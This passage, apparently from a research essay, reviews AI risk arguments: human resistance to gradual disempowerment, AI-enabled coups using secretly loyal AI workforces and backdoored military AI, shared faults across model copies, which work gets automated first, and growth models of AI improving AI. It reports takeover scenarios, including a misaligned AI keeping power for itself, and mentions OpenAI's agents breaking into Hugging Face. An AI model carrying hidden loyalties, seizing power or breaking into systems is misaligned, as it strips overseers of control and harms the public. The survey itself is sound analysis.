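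Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as spectators, describing many processes that speed up the loss of human influence but almost none that slow it down. He considers a smooth decline implausible because disruptive technological change has repeatedly produced organised resistance.

His examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. More recently, film and television writers in the United States went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier groups. He also expects some people to rebel simply because they feel AI limits their freedom, while others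 become attached to AI companions or depend on AI companies for their living. These groups could end up in open conflict.

Jedlička also questions whether disempowerment would happen everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of labour protection and market regulation, and the Communist Party controls much of the Chinese economy, so AI will probably spread through these places in different ways and at different speeds. Resistance could even begin before AI is very capable. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how companies and governments develop it.

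This critique weakens the claim of a smooth decline more than the claim that people could lose control. Jedlička's own history contains many defeats. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived, and a failed revolt can strengthen the people it opposes. He also accepts that disempowerment could go on for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and he does not say under what conditions resistance succeeds.

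Much therefore depends on when people resist. Strikes work while employers still need the strikers, and protests are safest while the police might refuse to shoot. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both forms of pressure, partly because a state with advanced surveillance could predict unrest and stop it early. People might also notice the danger too late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before it is complete, so people who waited for wages to fall would by then have lost much of their bargaining power. Sahoo (2026) uses a simulation in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* to argue that standard safeguards only delay the outcome, but the result follows from his assumptions and is weak evidence.

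### Seizing power with fewer followers

AI workers could also help someone who set out to seize power. Every dictator relies on soldiers, police officers and civil servants, any of whom may refuse an order, reveal a plan or change sides. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this check, because a developer could make an entire AI workforce loyal to one person. After the coup, that leader could replace even the human supporters who had helped.

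Historical evidence strongly supports the idea that refusal matters. Davidson and colleagues note that soldiers have often refused to help with coups, and they cite the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him and both the attorney general and his deputy refused. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry that badly damaged Nixon. An AI official that obeyed at once would not have alerted the public in this way.

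Davidson and colleagues do not expect AI workers to be blindly loyal to leaders by default, but they describe how it might happen. In one scenario, an army rushes to replace soldiers with robots during a dispute with a rival power. The developer trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots sometimes obey illegal orders. In a civilian version, a popular president replaces officials with AI systems that put presidential instructions first and make only minimal legal checks.

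The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of models loyal to him, and those models could make their successors loyal to him too. Governments and armies might eventually buy these systems without knowing whom they served. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) contains a similar scenario, in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's newest system and begin to use it for their own purposes. That small group might be enough to carry out a coup, which traditionally needs many conspirators.

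Some of these routes depend on AI's abilities much more than others. Davidson and colleagues focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and they assume robots that can fully replace soldiers. Human-level AI that works only through a computer could not occupy a parliament building or guard a prison. Davidson and colleagues also note that today's methods for training AI to deceive its users produce crude, easily discovered deception.

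Human-level AI could, however, do the office work of repression. A government that wants to read everyone's messages, censor the press and build cases against its opponents needs a large staff, and some human employees may object. Davidson and colleagues argue that loyal AI workers in these jobs could greatly strengthen a leader even without robots. At the human level, the more plausible danger is therefore an elected leader who gradually removes the limits on his power but still needs the cooperation of human soldiers and police.

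Trained loyalty could also protect democracy. A developer that can train a million AI officials to obey one leader can also train them to refuse illegal orders, and nobody could bribe them or threaten their families. Davidson and colleagues recommend rules requiring such refusals, independent audits for secret loyalties, a limit on how many military AI systems one person may command, and military purchases of AI from several suppliers. But they see serious difficulties. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities may disagree about what is legal. An AI official may also know little about recent events, so a leader could deceive it with false reports more easily than he could deceive a person who follows the news.

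Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to attempt such a coup. They make a stronger case for what a leader could do with a loyal AI workforce than for how he would get one while courts, rivals and the developer's own employees could still object.

An attempted coup could also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned AI could then keep the power for itself.

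### One fault in many copies

An economy that runs on AI workers could also fail without anyone seeking power. Human employees tend to make different mistakes from one another, but copies of one model share weaknesses, and the developer may update them all on the same day. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time.

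Suppose 1,000 firms have separate payroll departments, each with a 1% chance of a serious breakdown in a given year. About ten will break down in a typical year. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use copies of one model, which has a 1% chance of a serious fault each year. The average is still ten breakdowns a year, but in 99 years out of 100 there are none, and in the remaining year payroll breaks down at all 1,000 firms at once. Employers could learn little from a long run of good years about how bad a failure would be.

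Buying AI from several developers would help only if their models had different weaknesses. A case from 2023 that did little harm suggests that they may not, because a flaw can pass from one company's models to another's. Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and hostile character that called itself Sydney, and users published many of the conversations. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could later make models from other companies, including Llama 3.1, behave the same way. They suggest that the published conversations had entered the training data of later models.

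The damage from a shared fault would depend on whether people could take over. For example, an update might make AI accounts clerks reject valid invoices as fraudulent, leaving suppliers to hospitals and supermarkets unpaid in the same week. A firm that still employed experienced clerks could process the urgent invoices by hand, but a firm that had dismissed them years earlier might have nobody who knew how.

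Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, explains how firms could lose the ability to recover from failures. AI produces work that looks good, so managers conclude that it has replaced their employees' skills and hire fewer beginners. The firm's output stays high, but fewer people learn how its systems work, and the firm discovers the loss only when something breaks. Rohde reviews existing studies, mostly of software development, and does not measure how many firms have lost this ability. His account is plausible for other industries, but he has not shown that it applies to them.

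A deliberate attack could be worse than an accident, because the attacker could choose the moment. Davidson and colleagues warn that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ways to take over the AI that controls an army, including hidden backdoors, instructions from insiders and cyberattacks. If one of these succeeded, the attacker could use the shared weakness to seize power rather than just cause a breakdown.

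The hardest step in this argument is getting from a very large breakdown to a catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for risks that affect about 10% of the world's population but still allow recovery. A long failure of payments or electricity in several large countries could meet that standard, but it would be much less likely to kill people on a very large scale or to end human control of the future. As Sienicki and Sienicki argue, anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail among people in many different places and conditions.

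Shared models can also be fixed faster than thousands of people can be retrained. A developer that can identify a faulty update can withdraw it from every copy within hours. An accidental fault would become a catastrophe only if the repair took so long that people ran out of food, water or medicine. That is most likely if the broken AI workers also run the power grid and communications that engineers need for the repair.

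This danger depends less than the other two on how capable AI becomes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them at a large enough scale or connect them to important decisions. Better AI would probably break down less often, but employers would trust it with more of their work and keep fewer people who could do that work without it.

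## The economic argument over which work is automated first

Gradual disempowerment, a single fault shared by many copies of an AI, and the takeover that Karnofsky expects by default all require AI workers throughout much of the economy. Whether human-level AI ever spreads that far depends partly on which jobs it takes over first.

If AI automates ordinary office jobs first, accounts clerks lose their jobs or end up supervising several AI clerks, while people still run the research at AI companies. Voters, unions and governments then get years of experience with human-level AI before anything superhuman exists, and they can change taxes and labour law in response to what goes wrong. But they also live with the dangers of wide deployment for longer.

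If AI research is automated first, most employers may skip human-level AI, and the first large human-level workforce may consist of AI researchers inside a few companies. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025 with AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts. They warn that AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to operate outside the company. Chan and colleagues add that current reporting rules either cover this internal use poorly or don't specify what companies should report.

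### The case for ordinary work first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that ordinary work will be automated before research and development, and that automating it will matter more. They were responding to the heads of AI companies, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect AI to benefit the world mainly by speeding up science.

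Erdil and Barnett's argument starts with how much research has contributed to past growth. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that growth came from more and better equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, which means getting more output from the same labour and equipment. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only about 0.2 points to research that private firms paid for. Erdil and Barnett add roughly another 0.2 points for public research, using an estimate by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens. Research therefore accounts for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20%. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

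Erdil and Barnett then compare research with labour in general. The United States spends about 20 times more on all labour than on research labour. The elasticity of output with respect to labour is about 0.6, so 10% more labour yields about 6% more output. They put the elasticity for research at about a fifth of that. If both figures held for large changes, doubling all labour would raise output by about 50%, compared with about 9% for doubling research. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, which they doubt, its elasticity would be about 0.3, half that of labour.

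Erdil and Barnett expect an economy full of AI workers to reinvest its output in more machines and infrastructure, and they think growth could eventually reach ten times today's rate or more. They expect most of the acceleration to come from the sheer amount of work AI does.

Their figures are a better guide to the value of automating everything than to the best use of the first AI workers. Suppose an economy with 100 million ordinary workers and 5 million researchers, all paid the same, acquires 5 million AI workers. In ordinary jobs, the AI workers would add 5% to the labour force and about 3% to output. In research, they would double the number of researchers and might eventually raise output by as much as 9%, though probably less without more laboratories and equipment. While AI workers are scarce, the economy as a whole could therefore gain more from using them in research.

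But employers choose where AI workers go, and they care about their own profits. Erdil and Barnett point out that the benefits of research mostly go to people other than the firm that pays for it. If a steelmaker invents a better process, competitors will soon copy it, but the steelmaker keeps all the savings from a cheaper accounts department. This is a good reason to expect most firms to automate their offices before their laboratories. The reason is much weaker for an AI company, because better AI is the product it sells and might also help with its next round of research. A government that fears a military rival might also care more about research on chips, weapons and computer security than about how much that research adds to economic growth.

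### How broad are a researcher's skills?

The other half of the argument concerns what abilities AI would need. Erdil and Barnett examined the 14 tasks that O*NET, a US database of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that 6 of them, such as writing journal articles and applying for grants, need only abstract reasoning. The others, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, also need physical skill, specialised equipment or long coordination with other people. Only one of the five most important tasks needed reasoning alone. They also had the model GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as needing more than reasoning.

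They conclude from this that AI able to do a researcher's whole job could already do most other jobs, so accounts clerks would lose their jobs well before medical scientists.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research because it includes physical tasks such as preparing tissue samples, whereas AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer. Toner and colleagues divide AI research work between research engineers, who write code, monitor experiments and fix bugs, and research scientists, who think of hypotheses, interpret odd results and decide which ideas deserve computing power. Epoch AI has since proposed a list of tasks specific to the field, in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, which could help developers describe in more detail where AI does and doesn't help.

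Erdil had already made the argument for AI research specifically in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil 2025). He says that people who picture a researcher as someone who writes code and reasons about results leave out the messy details of a real workplace. He therefore doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than other remote work. He thought AI would take about 20 years to automate all remote work, with around a 30% chance that it would take only ten.

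Erdil also expects shortages of computing power and data to hold back AI researchers that can add only their intelligence. He gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. But he calls his arguments "not very strong" and says that if they fail, such a speed-up is about as likely as not.

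### The case for AI research first

Like 80,000 Hours, Chan and colleagues think AI companies may well automate their own research before most other work, partly because it is digital and success is easy to measure. A developer can test whether a new training method improves a model's score, so it can generate thousands of attempts and reward the ones that work. Nobody has a comparable score for an accounts clerk's judgement about which late payment to mention to the finance director. The companies also have far more data about their own work than about anyone else's, and they stand to gain a large competitive advantage from automating it.

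AI companies' staff are also unusually good at using AI. They know which tasks a model can handle, and they test new models on the problems they are working on. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a leading company said he was using internal AI tools to produce about a thousand new practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself.

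The cost of AI workers may also favor automating AI research first. If the first ones cost $200 an hour to run, a manufacturer would keep its human clerk, but an AI company that pays a researcher $1 million a year, or about $500 an hour, would have a strong reason to switch. Unreliability also matters less in research than in most jobs. A researcher who has one excellent idea for every 99 bad ones may still be very valuable, while a payroll clerk has to get nearly every payment right.

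Someone could accept these reasons and still agree with Erdil that AI research is about as hard to automate as other remote work. They would expect it to be automated first because the companies that build AI understand that work best and most want to automate it. The dispute is therefore as much about what those companies choose to do as about what AI can do.

Paleka (2025) takes this reasoning furthest in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*. He argues that every company serious about winning the race is trying to automate one job, AI research, and has no reason yet to automate any other except to raise capital or earn money. The industry is small and can't pursue many goals at once, which he thinks explains why the only competent agents in 2025 were coding agents.

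Paleka expects that automation of AI developers' own research should advance fairly steadily, because they constantly look for ways to speed it up and adopt each gain as soon as it becomes available. Teachers and novelists would notice little for years and then a great deal at once, when the companies had finished automating research and turned to other jobs. He expects a year or two in which the models on sale perform much worse at such work than they could, because the best engineers are busy with something else. If he is right, a few years of little change in a profession are a poor guide to how long its members will keep their jobs.

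He also argues that AI can speed up research without doing a researcher's whole job. It can turn instructions into code, run experiments overnight and notice when a result looks wrong. Companies can record how their own researchers do these things and train models on the recordings. This weakens the argument from the medical scientist's 14 tasks, since an AI that did only some of a researcher's work could still bring superhuman AI closer.

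Even if AI research is automated first, other jobs might not follow immediately. Some of the experts convened by Toner and colleagues thought it self-evident that AI capable of doing AI research would also succeed at many other tasks. Others expected that developers would still have to collect large amounts of data about each industry, or learn its work through slow trial and error. For example, the accounts clerk's habits of dealing with a particular supplier are probably not in any company's training data. If they are right, large effects outside AI companies would come some time after automation inside them, and governments could use the delay to respond.

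### What had happened by late 2026

AI had advanced furthest in programming, which fits both accounts. Programming is an ordinary, well-paid occupation with many employers, and it is also a large part of AI research. A company that builds a better coding agent can sell it to banks and use it to train its next model, so it can pursue both aims. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) says Anthropic's early focus on coding brought in a steady stream of business customers.

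AI companies seem to have automated more of their own work than their customers have of theirs. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI systems, and that AI can automate a major component of AI research. He is describing a small and enthusiastic group, but the companies' published figures also show a steep rise. This differs from the order Erdil and Barnett predicted, in which AI would take over a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research completely.

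However, nobody has fully automated AI research, so events have not yet tested that prediction. In an October 2026 article, Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. The remaining tasks, such as choosing a research question and recognising a good answer, are much closer than coding is to the broad abilities that Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Their claim that the whole job is hard to automate has held up better than their claim about which work would be automated first.

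They were also right about where AI companies' revenue would come from. They advised the companies to build agents that could use commercial software and do standard office work, because these would earn more than systems that reasoned like Nobel Prize winners. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that much of the growth came from businesses that use its models to write software and handle office work. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000.

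This growth might still depend heavily on programmers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then to $16.8 billion, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), so growth slowed from about 150% in one quarter to 45% in the next. The article considers whether demand for the company's coding agent and other products is nearing saturation. If it is, and use in other office work doesn't make up the difference, broad automation will be further away than the revenue suggests.

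Anthropic's spending on computing power fits Paleka's account better. The company says its customers want more computing power than it has. Yet Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at most 27% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving them, down from as much as 44% a year earlier. About two thirds or more went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic was therefore giving up sales to develop better models. But the two-thirds share includes ordinary training runs, many of which produce the models that customers buy, so AI researchers weren't necessarily using most of the hardware.

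The companies' stated aims support Paleka more directly. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes from Anthropic's share prospectus that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. According to Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, every leading developer has publicly named AI that builds its own successors as a milestone. An ambition stated in a prospectus is good evidence of where a company will put its effort, though not of whether it will succeed.

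Recent revenue figures count against one of Erdil's forecasts. In 2025 he estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100, then a standard AI chip, or the equivalent computing power. That figure had hardly changed since ChatGPT appeared, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise until AI had automated the whole economy. But Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Although this is only one company, and revenue per dollar is a different measure from revenue per chip, the fivefold rise suggests that AI can become much more lucrative well before it does most people's jobs.

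### Would the public see it coming?

Erdil and Barnett expect the transition to be "diffuse and salient". By this they mean that automation will affect many industries instead of staying mostly within research, and that people will notice it because large numbers of workers will lose their jobs. Several such waves of automation would come before AI brought explosive growth or major advances in extending life. Public opinion would therefore change profoundly before the largest effects arrived, so it would be a mistake to plan for AI as if voters will think as they did in 2025.

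If they are right, a public backlash could give governments the support they need to restrain AI while it is still no better than a skilled person. The backlash could also backfire if it led to laws that protect office jobs, which would restrict the AI workers voters can see but might leave alone those doing research inside AI companies. Wide deployment would slow, and superhuman AI might then arrive before most people had worked alongside a human-level system.

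In an August 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos, one in five said that AI now did work they had once handed to a coworker or contractor. This is a change in how people delegate tasks, which is far from mass unemployment. The survey does not show that anyone lost a job as a result, and it could not have included many who had, because it covered only people in work.

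A backlash may have started anyway. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* refers to an already visible political backlash against AI, and warns that it will grow stronger if researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work. This is a passing remark, not a measurement of public opinion, so it only weakly supports Erdil and Barnett's prediction. It also doesn't specify what people were objecting to, which may have been the expected loss of their jobs, as Jedlička's idea of a social singularity suggests, or something other than work, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. If the cause was something other than work, opinion could turn against AI even if research is automated first and most people still have their jobs.

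## Growth models of AI that improves AI

If AI companies automate their own research before most other work, progress might speed up once and then slow again, or each improvement might bring the next one sooner. Economists study which would happen using a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. The model has only a few parameters, but nobody knows their values well for AI, and plausible values lead to opposite predictions.

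### The basic model

Chan and colleagues use this version:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of AI software. One way to measure it is by efficiency, so that A doubles when developers can train an equally good model with half the computing power. The left side, dA/dt, is the speed at which A rises, and E is the amount of research labour.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much faster discoveries come when more researchers work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make discoveries twice as fast. Economists usually expect a lower value, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount to A every year, so A grows by a smaller percentage each year.

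With only human researchers, companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace of progress. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed many more researchers over time just to sustain it.

Now suppose AI does all the research. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. E is then proportional to A, or E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the first equation gives:

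dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Doubling research effort eventually makes software four times as good if r is 2, but only about 1.4 times as good if r is 0.5.

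Even if r is below 1, replacing a few thousand human researchers with millions of AI researchers would speed up research a great deal at first. The gain would then fade as ideas became harder to find.

### Estimates of r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates r by comparing existing estimates of how fast software had improved in three fields of AI with the number of papers published in each field, a rough measure of research effort. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9.

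The estimates are very uncertain. Language models had the highest estimate, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21. For the other two fields, the intervals were 0.73 to 2.09 (computer vision) and 0.38 to 2.71 (reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards). Both include values at which progress would fade.

Counting papers also misses some of the research. Many language models use "residual connections", a design that draws heavily on computer vision research, so the count for language models leaves out some researchers who helped improve them. The data on results give only an average rate of improvement over the whole period, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that software improved at a constant rate.

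They also used a second method based on OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, the company's computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and staff the other third, these figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. This method leaves out academic researchers, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate.

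Chan and colleagues give another reason to think existing estimates of r are too high. The estimates cover years when computing power grew very fast, and some improvements that look like better software may have worked only because of the extra hardware. For example, the transformer, the design behind most language models, brings large gains in big training runs and only fairly small gains in small ones. But most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, and including these would raise r. The evidence is therefore compatible with r being above or below 1.

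### The 17-month calculation

To show how fast progress could accelerate, Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling therefore takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on recent estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed for training. The second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 months and the ninth only about two weeks. After all nine, which take about 17 months, the software is 512 times as good as at the start and is improving more than ten times as fast.

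But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes discoveries come 2.6 times as fast, when duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. They say the data are too poor to estimate the two exponents separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. However, the timetable depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be 1.39, but progress would take about 32 months to become ten times as fast. That is still very quick, but governments would have almost twice as long to respond.

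The formula also can't hold forever, because if the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or at least a millionfold. The 512-fold improvement needed for software to become ten times faster at improving is less than three orders of magnitude, well within this estimate. But the range depends on broad guesses about the model's inputs, since nobody can measure how efficient the best possible software would be.

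It is also unclear how much a higher A would matter. In the simplest version of the model, AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent, and Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, would arguably change little. Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the result a "labour explosion" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He adds that the model may be a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that helped more.

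### Not enough computers for the experiments

The 17-month calculation leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need to test their ideas. If a company had 1,000 times as many researchers but the same number of chips, many of the researchers would have to wait to run their tests.

How much this would slow them depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power by designing fewer and better experiments. If it is below 1, computing power limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

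For example, suppose that σ is 0.7, that labour (L) and computing power (K) have equal weight, and that both start at 1. The standard formula is then:

research input = (½ × K^(−0.43) + ½ × L^(−0.43))^(−2.33)

If L rises to 1,000 and K stays at 1, the labour term falls from 0.5 to about 0.026. The sum in brackets falls from 1 to 0.526, and research input rises about 4.5-fold. With unlimited labour, the labour term disappears, the sum is 0.5, and research input is still only about five times its original level.

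The same calculation with other values of σ gives very different results:

| Increase in research labour | Research input if σ = 0.7 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold | 4.6-fold |
| 100-fold | 3.7-fold | 10-fold | 35-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 4.5-fold | 32-fold | 330-fold |
| Unlimited | 5-fold | No limit | No limit |

The exact value of σ matters even when it is below 1. The forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works through a case equivalent to a σ of about 0.83, in which unlimited AI labour would speed up software progress about 30-fold, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. A shortage of computing power could therefore keep progress from accelerating indefinitely but still allow years of progress in a few months, at least until new ideas became much harder to find.

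The value of 2.58 in the table comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), a study of OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. Computing power and researchers are therefore probably good substitutes.

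Whitfill and Wu then assumed that as the best models grow, a test that shows what works at full size also needs more computing power. They therefore counted how many experiments near the size of the best models a company could run, rather than its computing power. Each such experiment had become more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

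Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They also had no direct data on how much computing power the companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, the ratio a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself may also be wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments.

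Ho and Whitfill consider the case between these extremes, in which σ is exactly 1. Progress then has no ceiling, but AI labour accounts for only part of research effort. If computing power accounts for the other two thirds, the effective value of r is a third of the original estimate. The range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.63, and progress slows. In the 17-month example, the second doubling would take about 6.6 months instead of 3.4, and the third almost ten.

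This is the most serious objection to the 17-month calculation. The calculation holds only if AI researchers can learn much more from each experiment than human researchers have, or if computing power matters much less than companies' spending on it suggests.

Developers already use results from small models to predict how larger ones will perform, and AI might become much better at this. But Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes research suggesting that the new algorithms that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, but this may not help if developers use the same efficiency gains to train larger models, because the experiments then have to grow as well.

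Cunningham and colleagues suggest that past research may exaggerate the problem. Companies expected to have more computing power every year, so they had little reason to look for methods that work well without more. AI researchers with a fixed number of chips might look for different improvements, much as university laboratories with small budgets already do.

### Data, stubborn tasks and waiting

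Developers can also run short of data. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics, programming and AI research, models can learn from their own attempts instead, because a computer can check the results. Checking results in biology often requires slow and expensive laboratory experiments.

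Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help with AI research, from "broad" ones, which help the wider economy. Only narrow abilities have to improve for the feedback loop to continue, so AI could become very good at improving AI without becoming much better at other work.

Other limits come from research tasks that AI can't do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, it would go at most a hundred times as fast. The limit therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, and Chan and colleagues say there are no data on which tasks these will be.

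AI might also use up the easy improvements. If the code that runs on a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, better code can at most double the speed. In a test by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a sign that extra spending on AI researchers currently brings rapidly falling returns. However, the agents' curve comes from a single run, and better models might not level off at the same point.

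Training time could also slow growth. A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, while the ninth doubling in the 17-month example takes two weeks. If a company could improve its software only by training a new model every three months, each model would have to be about 64 times as good as the last to keep that pace. Companies could wait less by improving an existing model or making training faster, but it is unclear how much time either could save.

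Ord thinks models of an intelligence explosion have neglected this delay. He calls the time needed for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time". The equations above can reach infinity in a finite time because they treat improvement as continuous. But improvements come in steps, and only a limited number of steps fit into a year unless each takes much less time than the last.

He illustrates this with an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But designing and manufacturing a new generation of chips takes some minimum time, so at some point the steps stop getting shorter.

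Ord expects growth might then go through several stages. At first people do the research and progress is steady. As AI takes over, generation times fall and progress accelerates. Once generation times can't fall any further, progress becomes steady again at a much higher rate, and finally it slows as AI approaches some limit. He also shows that accelerating growth is weak evidence about where the process will end. If an AI's measured ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but its ability wouldn't become infinite on any particular date.

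Ord's argument makes infinite growth much less plausible, but it does little to rule out very fast growth. If every generation took three months and each model was ten times as good as the last, software would improve 10,000-fold in a year without any acceleration. He suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, which could show whether generations were getting shorter.

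### Is AI research already sustaining its own acceleration?

Chan and colleagues ask what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already helps research enough that progress would keep speeding up even if human labour, computing power and other outside inputs did not grow. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They conclude that acceleration would sustain itself if a one-point gain on the index raised research productivity by at least 15%.

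The threshold is crossed when the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is the return to research. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the assumed value is 1. The second is how much a better model raises research effort, which is unknown. The third is how strongly a model's score responds to better software. Its assumed value is 6.5, which means that software has to become roughly 15% more efficient to gain a point. With a return of 1, research effort must also grow by about 15% per point to keep up the pace. If the extra point by itself makes researchers that much more productive, progress no longer depends on hiring more people or buying more chips.

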